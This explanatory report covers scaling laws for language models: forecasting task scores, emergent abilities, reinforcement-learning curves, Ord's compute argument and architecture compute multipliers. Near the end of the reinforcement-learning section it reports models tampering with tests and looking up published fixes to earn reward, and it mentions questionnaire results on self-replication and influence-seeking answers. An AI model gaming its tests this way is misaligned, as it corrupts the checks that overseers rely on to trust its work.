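Many useful tasks require a model to write its own answer rather than choose from a list. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematics problems of this kind, which a model can attempt repeatedly. The score, pass-at-k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The paper uses Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and fits the negative logarithm of the score with a floor plus a power law in compute.

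More attempts made the law simpler. On GSM8K, the floor shrank to almost nothing by about 100 attempts, and the scaling exponent rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. To forecast the largest model reliably, the group needed smaller models with at least about a hundredth of its compute, or about a thirtieth with 10,000 attempts. The group also tried replacing compute in the law with the probability that a model gives to a worked reference solution. The constants of that law were stable even when the fit used only models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its predictions were about as accurate as those of the compute law.

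Hu, Pan and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network. It predicts the scores for the rest of a training run from the scores in the first 20 percent and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. They trained it on 144 public training runs and 66 tasks. Its average error on new runs was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid laws, even though the researchers gave those laws the true future loss. On model families unlike those used to fit them, the sigmoid laws had errors about four times as large as on familiar families.

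Only part of this improvement comes from using individual tokens. On the ten tasks that the paper lists separately, a version of the network given the early scores but no losses had an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the sigmoid laws and 1.8 for the full network. By that measure, about four-fifths of the gain came from using scores from the start of the run. The method is therefore better suited to deciding whether to continue a run than to forecasting a larger one before launch.

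### Are sudden abilities real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that researchers can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

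Suppose a problem takes ten equally hard steps, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Suppose also that the negative logarithm of the chance of getting a step right starts at 1 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, as a reducible loss with an exponent of 0.30 would.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
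| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 73% |

The chance of getting one step right rises by less with each row, while ten-step success rises from almost zero to more than half. On a test of 100 such problems, the smallest model would almost always score zero, and the next one would score zero about half the time. A tester would probably report that the ability appears at around a hundredfold increase in scale.

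In principle, a forecaster could still predict the leap if they could measure the tiny success rates of the first models. The negative logarithm of ten-step success is 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving in every row, which exactly follows the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues. Gadre and colleagues point out that a formula of this kind is a special case of their error curve.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on addition. According to Quanta Magazine, when they gave credit for each correct digit instead of the whole sum, ability improved gradually rather than suddenly. Quanta also reports that other scientists don't think this fully rules out emergence.

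One objection is that people usually care about the strict score, and a better curve for individual digits does not show when the whole sum will be right. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore kept the strict score and measured it more finely. It let a model attempt a question up to 100,000 times, stopped after one or two successes, and divided the successes by the attempts. Small models that appeared to fail completely on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and the success rate rose steadily with model size.

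They fitted the same kind of law as in the ten-step example to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. With a separate curve for each question, they forecast a score of 5.99 percent on HumanEval, which matched the result. On the task of naming a film from a string of emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability, they forecast 0.31 percent and the result was 0.26 percent. These are short extrapolations, because the 2.4-billion-parameter model is less than twice the size of the largest model they fitted.

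Some abilities improved at an accelerating rate that the law could not fit. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up deliberately odd patterns from examples in its prompt, and on five of them the exponent grew with model size. This can't be explained by the tasks having many steps. If the steps differ in difficulty, the easy ones improve first and the hardest one then limits progress, so the exponent shrinks over time.

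They suggest instead that a large model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that the best one determines the result. Suppose each training run uses ten times the compute of the one before. For one mechanism, the negative log of the success rate starts at 4 and falls by a fifth with each run. For another, it starts at 100 and falls by four-fifths. The first three runs succeed 1.8, 4.1 and 7.7 percent of the time, because the slowly improving mechanism is still the better one. Extending that trend gives a forecast of 13 percent for the fourth run, but the faster mechanism is better by then and the result is 45 percent. The group's only support for this explanation is that a curve with two mechanisms fits the data better, which is weak evidence that such mechanisms exist.

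Some jumps don't come from strict scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, attributes some reported cases to the choice of score, but also cites sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. One example is the task of Caballero and colleagues, in which the loss stays flat for hundreds of steps and then drops. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups, one that has learned a skill and one that hasn't. Averaging over the seeds would make such a skill seem to develop gradually.

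Some abilities do emerge suddenly as models grow, while others improve gradually and only seem to jump because the scoring is strict. You can't tell which kind a given ability is from small models' scores on an ordinary test. Strict scoring explains enough of the famous examples that a jump in accuracy alone is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

### Forecasting from scores near chance

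When every small model scores near chance, one remedy is to forecast a soft metric first, as Marin did for its Delphi models. For example, the probability a model assigns to the right answer changes long before its accuracy does.

Soft metrics can understate a model's confidence when it spreads its probability over several wordings of the right answer, so the format of the question matters a great deal. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats for MMLU. When models answered with a letter, the best one scored 82.0 percent, but scale explained only 28 percent of the variation in their losses. When they scored the text of each answer without seeing the list of options, scale explained 68 percent of the variation, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7 percent. A mixed format, which lists the options and measures the probability of the full label and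 answer together, kept almost all of the accuracy, at 81.3 percent, and scale explained 61 percent of the variation.

Another remedy is to make the test easier by giving the model varying amounts of help. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this by showing the first part of a worked solution, showing the solution with some of its words hidden, or adding a stronger model's next-token scores to those of the model under test. On GSM8K, Delphi models below about 10²² FLOP score close to zero. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7 percent.

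Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, and raising the hint level affects accuracy much as adding compute does. The group therefore models accuracy with a single sigmoid that has the logarithm of compute and the hint level as additive terms in its exponent. They use the easier versions of the test to estimate how fast accuracy climbs with scale, then set the hint level to zero to forecast accuracy on the real test.

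With hints from a stronger model that could see the solution, Delphi runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP were enough to forecast the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points of the true 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same runs gave a forecast 13 points too low, and one fitted to runs of up to 10²² FLOP was still 12 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons leave out cases where every model scores zero or every model scores above zero, so they concentrate on tests that ordinary laws handle badly. Even so, the GSM8K forecast extrapolated compute by a factor of 1,000, far more than the other methods in this section have managed for a hard task.

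### How often task forecasts work

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had picked their 17. They checked how often a task's score is linear in the loss after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. The relationship was roughly linear for only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped.

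Comparing models trained on different text requires measuring their losses on some common text, and the choice of common text can reverse the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the common text was C4. When the common text was programming code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner.

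Two laboratories can also get different trends on the same benchmark. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks used in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a later one by Ian Magnusson and others, and found different trends on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in the later one, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the later study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

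Defenders of task forecasts blame much of this on how researchers run the tests. Held and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to prompt formats and all-or-nothing scoring, and find that MMLU, which others had called unpredictable, scales smoothly in their mixed format. The Apple team cites the 39 percent result as the view it set out to challenge. Scores on the twelve benchmarks it tested followed a simple law, but the team fitted only runs that were clearly above chance.

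These answers weaken the 39 percent figure without refuting it. Most of the models behind it were small, and many tasks in the pool were too hard for them, so some of the missing trends might appear with larger models or better prompts. Lourie and colleagues say that their result describes current practice and that better methods may overcome the difficulties. But a developer has to forecast a particular task with the models and prompts at hand, so it makes sense to plot that task's scores first and to forecast only if the larger runs of the ladder already follow a curve.

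### Gains that differ between kinds of text

Average scores also hide the fact that some abilities improve faster than others. Held and colleagues measure this with a relative scaling law, the ratio of the errors on two kinds of text:

G(C) = E₁/E₂ = γ·C^Δ

Here γ is the initial gap, and Δ describes how it changes as compute grows. The first kind of text catches up if Δ is negative and falls further behind if Δ is positive. The group trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three collections of text.

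On MMLU, the gaps between subjects narrowed. For models trained on one of the collections, the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61 over that range, and the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56. Between varieties of English, however, some gaps widened. Relative to American English, results on Canadian English improved slightly with each tenfold increase in compute, while results on Sri Lankan and Nigerian English worsened. On one collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but by 10²⁰ FLOP Nigerian English was about 5 percent behind American English and Singaporean English about 2 percent behind. Varieties with more English speakers online improved faster, with a correlation of more than 0.8.

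A test on small models can therefore identify the wrong weakness. A team that ranks varieties of English by their scores at 10¹⁸ FLOP would get a different order at 10²⁰, and might try to fix a gap that scaling up would have closed.

### Foreseeing dangerous capabilities

For a dangerous capability, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, a developer mainly needs to know the scale at which a model reaches a certain level of skill, which is harder to forecast than an average score. Suppose the largest small model succeeds at such a task 0.7 percent of the time and the developer wants extra safeguards in place at 10 percent. Under the direct law, the model reaches that level with about 13 times the compute if the exponent is 0.3, about 48 times if it is 0.2, and about 7 times if it is 0.4. Exponents that differ this much can be hard to tell apart when the measured success rates are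 close to zero.

A low score may also hide a risk. Someone who can check whether an attack worked can keep trying, and at a 0.7 percent success rate per attempt, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed about half the time. For such tasks, pass-at-k is a more relevant score than single-attempt accuracy, and a test of 100 questions with one attempt each is too coarse to measure success rates this low.

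People can use a smooth curve to foresee a new ability only if they measure the right quantity early enough, and Hu, Liu and colleagues found abilities whose improvement sped up even when they measured it finely. The evidence therefore doesn't support the suggestion by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument might settle the worry that larger models will acquire abilities nobody can predict. Hu, Liu and colleagues warn that, without an understanding of how a model does a task, improvement may later outpace any curve fitted to its early stage. Forecasts would then predict the ability too late, so a cautious developer would act well before the predicted date.

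van Adrichem and colleagues hope that forecasts of task scores will help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities, and their method suits abilities that small models barely have. It needs a correct worked solution for every problem, though, and for some dangerous tasks that solution is itself something a laboratory would rather not write down.

Laboratories also need to separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Held and colleagues applied their relative laws to questionnaires about risky behavior. As compute grew, models assigned more probability to answers that favored self-improvement, influence over people and self-replication, while the probability of answers that favored scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell. These results measure which answers are likely under a pretrained model, and a model can assign high probability to a statement about copying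 itself without being able to do it.

Because the forecasts are uncertain, a developer can also test for the capability during the run. If a model succeeds 5 percent of the time and the exponent is 0.3, doubling the compute raises the rate to about 9 percent. An exponent of 0.7, far steeper than usual, would raise it to only 16 percent. Testing at every doubling would therefore catch most abilities before they had gone far past a 10 percent threshold. These tests would slightly underestimate the final success rate, because a model improves when the learning rate is lowered at the end of training. Later training on the task itself can raise the rate further.

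## Predicting the payoff from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The task forecasts so far mostly describe models straight after pretraining, but developers now spend a growing part of their budget on later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. Reward-training compute is all the compute used in this stage, including the large share used to write the attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used 64 of a run's 80 chips to write attempts and 16 to update the model. Developers can also let the finished model write more reasoning tokens, the working it produces before its final answer, but this uses more compute for every answer.

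Next-token loss is a poor way to measure gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, because it tracks how well a model predicts existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, and two very different solutions earn the same reward if both reach the right answer. Researchers therefore plot the pass rate on problems kept out of training. The pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so every curve must eventually flatten.

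### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. Suppose R₀ is 25 percent, A is 65 percent, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.7. The last column of the table extends the tangent to the curve at its midpoint, with compute on a logarithmic axis.

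| Reward-training compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate on the curve | Pass rate on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.5% | 21.4% |
| 4,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 16,000 | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| 64,000 | 64.6% | 92.1% |

Far above C_mid, the formula simplifies to A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This has the same form as the one-variable pretraining law, but with performance rising toward a ceiling, A, instead of loss falling toward a floor. Khatri and colleagues first tried fitting this simpler form to their 100,000-GPU-hour training run of an 8-billion-parameter model. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100 percent. Excluding the data below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 74 percent. The full S-shaped curve gave 64.5 percent on both ranges, and the run leveled off at about 65 percent.

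Of roughly 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 were held out, and the model was tested on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. The fits usually skip the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and often unsteadily. For the run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit to the first half predicted the second half closely. For a mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

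These are extrapolations by factors of two and about three within a run already under way, whereas Marin's pretraining forecast for its largest Delphi model extrapolated about 300-fold from separate small runs. A developer can use the reward-training curve to judge whether a run is worth continuing, but the curve is much less informative about a run with a new model, because the ceiling is specific to one model and one set of problems. The mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reward-training compute.

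The curve is also useful for ranking recipes. Three identical runs gave ceilings that differed by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error. If two recipes' ceilings differ by more than that, they prefer the recipe with the higher ceiling. Otherwise, they refit both curves with the average ceiling and prefer the recipe with the larger B.

Ranking runs by an early score would often give a different order from ranking them by their ceiling. Runs with smaller batches looked better at first and then fell behind. Increasing the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Undoing that change in the finished recipe, ScaleRL, made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the value of one change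 depends on the rest of the recipe.

A fitted ceiling also assumes that training stays stable. The team's starting recipe broke down beyond about 3,500 GPU-hours, which the formula could not have predicted. By then, more than a tenth of the model's answers were hitting the length limit.

### Microsoft's straight lines

Other developers report gains that look like the straight line in the table. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, whose pretraining design was chosen through tests on a scaling ladder. Reinforcement learning began from a version that had never been trained on worked reasoning. Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, over what Microsoft calls "many thousands of steps". The published curves cover AIME 2025 (a mathematics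 competition), a hard subset of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and SWE-Bench Verified (which tests whether a model can repair real software). The finished model scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025.

The AIME and LiveCodeBench lines combine several training runs. When training collapsed, Microsoft took a fresh copy of the pretrained model, trained it on about a million successful solutions from earlier training, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. It used the same method to switch to newer pretrained models. The limit on answer length also doubled repeatedly, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. The smooth lines are evidence that a capable team can keep improving scores, but weak evidence that a fixed training recipe would have produced the same results.

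Counting steps also understates the compute used, because each step takes more compute when answers are longer. If the pass rate rises 10 points while the number of steps grows tenfold and the average answer becomes four times longer, compute has grown about fortyfold. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is then only about 6 points.

The choice of curve matters once a forecast extends beyond the fitted range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to a 14-billion-parameter model over 200 steps of reward training, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Within the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run with some programming problems mixed in flattened as the S-curve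 predicted. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from the data at the halfway point which curve a run will follow. At twice the compute, forecasts for the average score and for mathematics held up well, but those for programming and planning were less reliable.

### Ord's argument

Even when accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, a shallow slope means that each gain takes a great deal of compute. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy on AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used for reasoning per answer. Over a roughly 100-fold increase in compute, longer reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At the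 reinforcement learning rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3, the next model, is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

The slopes are easier to use if success rates are converted to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Raising the success rate from 20 to 80 percent multiplies the odds by 16. On Ord's figures, ten times the reasoning tokens therefore multiplies the odds by 4, and ten times the reward-training compute multiplies them by 2. A model that solves half of its problems would solve 80 percent with ten times the tokens, or 67 percent with ten times the compute.

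Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates equate a 100-fold increase in training compute with a roughly 1,000-fold increase in reasoning compute. If reward training needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning does, matching one of those steps would take a millionfold increase in reward training. Ord attributes this to how little the model learns per FLOP of reward training. In pretraining, it learns from every token, whereas a reasoning attempt thousands of tokens long may provide only one right-or-wrong signal.

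Such poor returns were still worthwhile while reward training used a tiny part of the compute budget. The table shows the compute needed for the next tenfold increase in reward training, with pretraining held at 1.

| Reward-training compute | Total training compute | Total after ten times more reward training | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
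| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord judged in October 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had already reached the third row and that other leading developers were close. If so, longer reasoning would be the main remaining way to turn compute into ability, and it takes extra compute every time the model is used.

### How well the argument holds up

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the exchange rates are less certain, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and Ord calls the comparison with pretraining an educated guess. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as longer reasoning for the same gain, instead of twice as many, the millionfold increase would shrink to about 30,000-fold.

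The slope also varies a great deal between runs. In Khatri and colleagues' longest run, B was about 1.7, so ten times the compute multiplied the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by about 50. Ord's figures give a factor of 2 for the plain odds. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Khatri and colleagues' model was approaching a ceiling of 64.5 percent and had little left to gain afterwards, but they do show that compute doesn't produce gains at a single fixed rate. A run that improves quickly but soon levels off may also be a worse use of compute than one that improves slowly but keeps going.

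Ord's accounting separates the effect of reward training from the effect of longer reasoning, although the two arrived together. Ord credits reward training with enabling o1 to use reasoning about 30 times longer than its base model's, and attributes most of the gain to that extra length. Ho and Berg (2025) separately estimated that reasoning models were worth about ten times the pretraining compute. Ord's exchange rates imply almost the same figure, since a 30-fold increase in reasoning is worth roughly ten times the pretraining compute. The agreement supports the estimated size of the first jump, but neither estimate shows that a second jump of that kind is available.

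The best evidence on how to divide a budget comes from a much smaller setting. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models from scratch, first on records of human games, then on example reasoning written as sequences of moves, and finally by reward on puzzles. A model earned its reward only if every move in the solution was correct. Using 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, they fitted

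R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the reward-training compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the pass rate at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C.

Pretraining loss strongly predicted the pass rate after reward training, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reward training. The loss forecasts in earlier sections can therefore also help predict how much a model will gain from reward training.

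The best share of compute for reward training grew with the total budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5 to 32 percent. In the fitted law, it rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million. This partly answers Ord, but at those shares most of the compute still goes to pretraining, and the two stages have to grow together. The largest budget in that fit was 10²¹ FLOP, about ten thousand times less than the pretraining compute of a frontier model. The experiments also used chess, which has a small set of legal moves and an exact check on every answer. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same two patterns, with pretraining that ranged from 10 to 200 billion tokens.

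Laboratories can also change the method instead of scaling the same one a millionfold. Khatri and colleagues got large differences in ceiling by changing only the recipe. Ord also assumed that pretraining progress had stalled, but in November 2026 OpenAI was publishing the losses of its base models as a measure of progress. Ord's argument is therefore a reasonable warning about scaling one method on a fixed base model, but a poor basis for predicting when progress will stop.

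### Tasks without a checkable reward

Every curve in this section comes from problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri and colleagues measured their curves on problems from the same collection as the training problems. They found that scores on separate tests also tended to rise, but left open how far reward training generalises.

Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A developer therefore could not have used the improvement in mathematics to predict the changes on other tasks, even knowing exactly what the training data contained.

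Their explanation is that reward training changes which strategies a model tends to choose. They compared 16 answers per question from Qwen3 before and after training, and the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If another task needs a strategy that mathematics training has made rarer, the score on that task drops. The same shift can hide a loss within mathematics, where the trained models often solved more problems than the original model on a single attempt but fewer when each was allowed 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen3 rarely solved, single-attempt success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. A developer who tracks only single-attempt success would miss this difference between the two tasks.

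In Microsoft's experience, including mathematics and science problems in training also improved its model's software engineering and tool use, but training on software engineering and tool use did not measurably improve its mathematics and science.

Some tasks never enter the training set. Microsoft dropped questions with no checkable answer, such as open-ended forum discussions, and rewrote proofs as questions with a definite answer because a proof is hard to grade without a stronger AI judge. It trained separately for helpfulness and safety, which it describes as less objectively defined goals. AI judges can reward things that a program cannot check, but they also use compute, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts as part of the reward-training budget.

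Even a checkable reward can be misleading. Microsoft found its models looking up the published fix for a software problem, searching the project's saved history for it, and tampering with the tests. It blocked network access, removed the later history and restored the test files before grading. If Microsoft had missed this cheating, the pass rate would have risen just as smoothly, and a curve fitted to it would have predicted further gains from cheating.

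## How developers compare two architectures by their scaling curves

Suppose a team trains its usual design and a new one with 10²⁰ FLOP each, and the usual design reaches a loss of 2.70 nats while the new one reaches 2.67. The new design is better at that size, but the team can't easily tell how much a gap of 0.03 nats is worth in chips or money, and at 10²⁵ FLOP the gap could be wider, narrower or reversed. Microsoft AI found that the apparent benefits of new designs often diminish as compute grows, and it gathers evidence at several sizes before it changes its baseline.

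A test at one size can also give one design more compute than the other. A looped Transformer runs the same block of layers more than once for each token. *SMELT* (2026), a study of such models, gives the example of a 12-layer model looped to 24 layers, which stores half the weights of an ordinary 24-layer model but uses roughly as much compute per token. If the looped model beats an ordinary 12-layer model, the reason may be the extra compute rather than the looping.

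Developers avoid both problems by comparing curves and expressing the difference as a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the baseline needs to match the candidate.

### Calculating the compute multiplier

The team first trains a scaling ladder for the baseline and fits the one-variable law to it:

f(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

It then trains the candidate at several budgets. Suppose one candidate run uses compute C′ and ends at a loss of L′. Solving the baseline's law for the compute that would give the same loss yields

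f⁻¹(L′) = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/a)

and the compute multiplier is

f⁻¹(L′) / C′

A multiplier of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30 percent more compute than the candidate to reach the same loss. A multiplier below 1 means that the candidate is worse than the baseline.

Suppose the baseline's scaling law is f(C) = 1.8 + 0.9·C^(−0.15), where C is compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. The candidate's run at 10²⁰ FLOP ended at a loss of 2.67, so its reducible loss is 0.87. The baseline reaches the same loss at C = (0.9/0.87)^(1/0.15), or 1.25 units. The multiplier is therefore 1.25, meaning the baseline needs a quarter more compute to close the gap of 0.03 nats. The table adds two other candidate runs.

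| Candidate's compute (FLOP) | Candidate's loss | Baseline's loss at the same compute | Compute the baseline needs to match | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.05 | 3.07 | 1.12 × 10¹⁹ | 1.12 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.67 | 2.70 | 1.25 × 10²⁰ | 1.25 |
| 10²¹ | 2.40 | 2.44 | 1.49 × 10²¹ | 1.49 |

The loss gap grows by less than 0.02 nats from the first row to the last, but the extra compute the old design would need to match the new one rises from 12 to 49 percent. The multiplier is sensitive to small errors in the loss. If the middle run had ended at 2.666 instead of 2.670, its multiplier would be 1.29.

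The baseline's training runs have to extend to more compute than the candidate's. In the last row, the baseline needs 1.49 × 10²¹ FLOP, so if its largest run used 10²¹ FLOP, the multiplier in that row depends on extrapolating the baseline's curve.

### When the scaling exponents differ

The three runs in the example show a scale-dependent gain. To see where it comes from, write A₁ and a₁ for the candidate's constants and A₂ and a₂ for the baseline's, and suppose that both designs have the same floor. A candidate run with compute C has the reducible loss A₁·C^(−a₁). The baseline reaches the same value with compute (A₂/A₁)^(1/a₂)·C^(a₁/a₂), and dividing by C gives

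multiplier = (A₂/A₁)^(1/a₂) · C^(a₁/a₂ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the candidate's exponent is larger, the multiplier grows without limit as compute increases. In the example, the candidate's exponent is about 0.159 and the baseline's is 0.15, so the multiplier rises by about 15 percent with each tenfold increase in compute and would be about 2.3 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Noise in a fit can easily hide a difference of 0.009 between two exponents, but that difference determines whether the new design is equivalent to 1.5 times as much compute or more than twice as much.

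Two curves with the same floor and different exponents cross once, at

C = (A₁/A₂)^(1/(a₁ − a₂))

In the example, the two curves cross at a little under 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A team that tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have found the new design slightly worse and probably dropped it.

A crossing beyond the data is much harder to locate. Suppose the multiplier is 0.80 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 0.90 at 10²⁰. If the trend continues, the candidate catches up at about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the second run's final loss had been 0.008 nats higher, its multiplier would have been 0.85 and the predicted crossing about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is about sixty times as much compute.

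Both kinds of gain occur in practice. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new sparse design with a standard mixture of experts. The fitted exponents agreed to three digits, and the measured multiplier stayed between 1.13 and 1.29 over four scales, with no trend. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found both kinds in one set of experiments. A deeper and narrower Transformer had a flat multiplier of about 1.08 over the standard shape. A Transformer that grows partway through training by copying its middle layers had a multiplier of 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 1.55 at 10²⁰. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better designs lower the curve without steepening it. Chen and colleagues say most researchers still expect this, and they present the growing Transformer's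 result as an exception.

They then tested the growing design by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curves. Its final loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. From the fitted curves, they estimated a multiplier of 1.8 at that budget and projected 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. But they did not train a standard Transformer at the larger budget, so the run tested only one of the two curves, not the gap between them. The true multiplier would be above 1.8 if a standard model only matched its forecast, and below 1.8 if it beat its forecast by a clearly wider margin than the growing design did. The projection to 10²⁵ FLOP is for about 8,000 times the compute of the test run.

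Some of these numbers depend on how researchers handle the floor. Chen and colleagues fitted it on the standard Transformer and used the same value for every design. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), which studies a change to the connections between layers, likewise uses a single floor of 0.72 for four designs. It finds that the standard design would need, on average across four sizes, 1.58 times as much compute to match the new one. That average is a poor guide to other sizes because it hides whether this multiplier was rising or falling. If each design has its own floor, the multiplier no longer follows a power law. The design with the lower floor eventually wins whatever the exponents, and once its loss is below the other's floor, no amount of compute would let the other catch up. Small runs give little information about the floor, so a shared floor is often the safer assumption,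 though it rules out one way in which designs could differ.

### A design that wins late and a lead that fades

An architecture that does worse in small tests can do better in larger ones, as models that loop their middle layers show. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on 100 million unique tokens, varying model size and the number of loops. At the smallest budget, the best number of loops was about 1.4, and a model with seven loops did worse than one without looping. At the largest budget, the best number was 6.7, and looping lowered the loss by 0.11 nats. They suggest that a model overfits with the parameters it stores, and that looping adds depth without adding stored parameters. If so, looping can help only once the budget is large enough for overfitting to matter. On fresh text, the best number of loops stayed between one and two at every budget, so a test there would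 have missed the effect.

The opposite case comes from ArchSpace, a public platform for testing architectures, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues launched in November. Their paper, *ArchSpace* (2026), fits scaling curves to two baseline designs. Qwen3.5 mixes recurrent layers with attention, and OLMo3 uses attention throughout, mostly over a limited window of recent text. The table shows Qwen3.5's lead on the fitted curves, with multipliers calculated from the predicted losses.

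| Compute (FLOP) | OLMo3's predicted loss | Qwen3.5's lead (nats) | Qwen3.5's multiplier over OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.51 | 0.050 | 1.27 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.08 | 0.044 | 1.31 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.74 | 0.026 | 1.23 |
| 10²¹ (extrapolated) | 2.47 | 0.002 | 1.02 |

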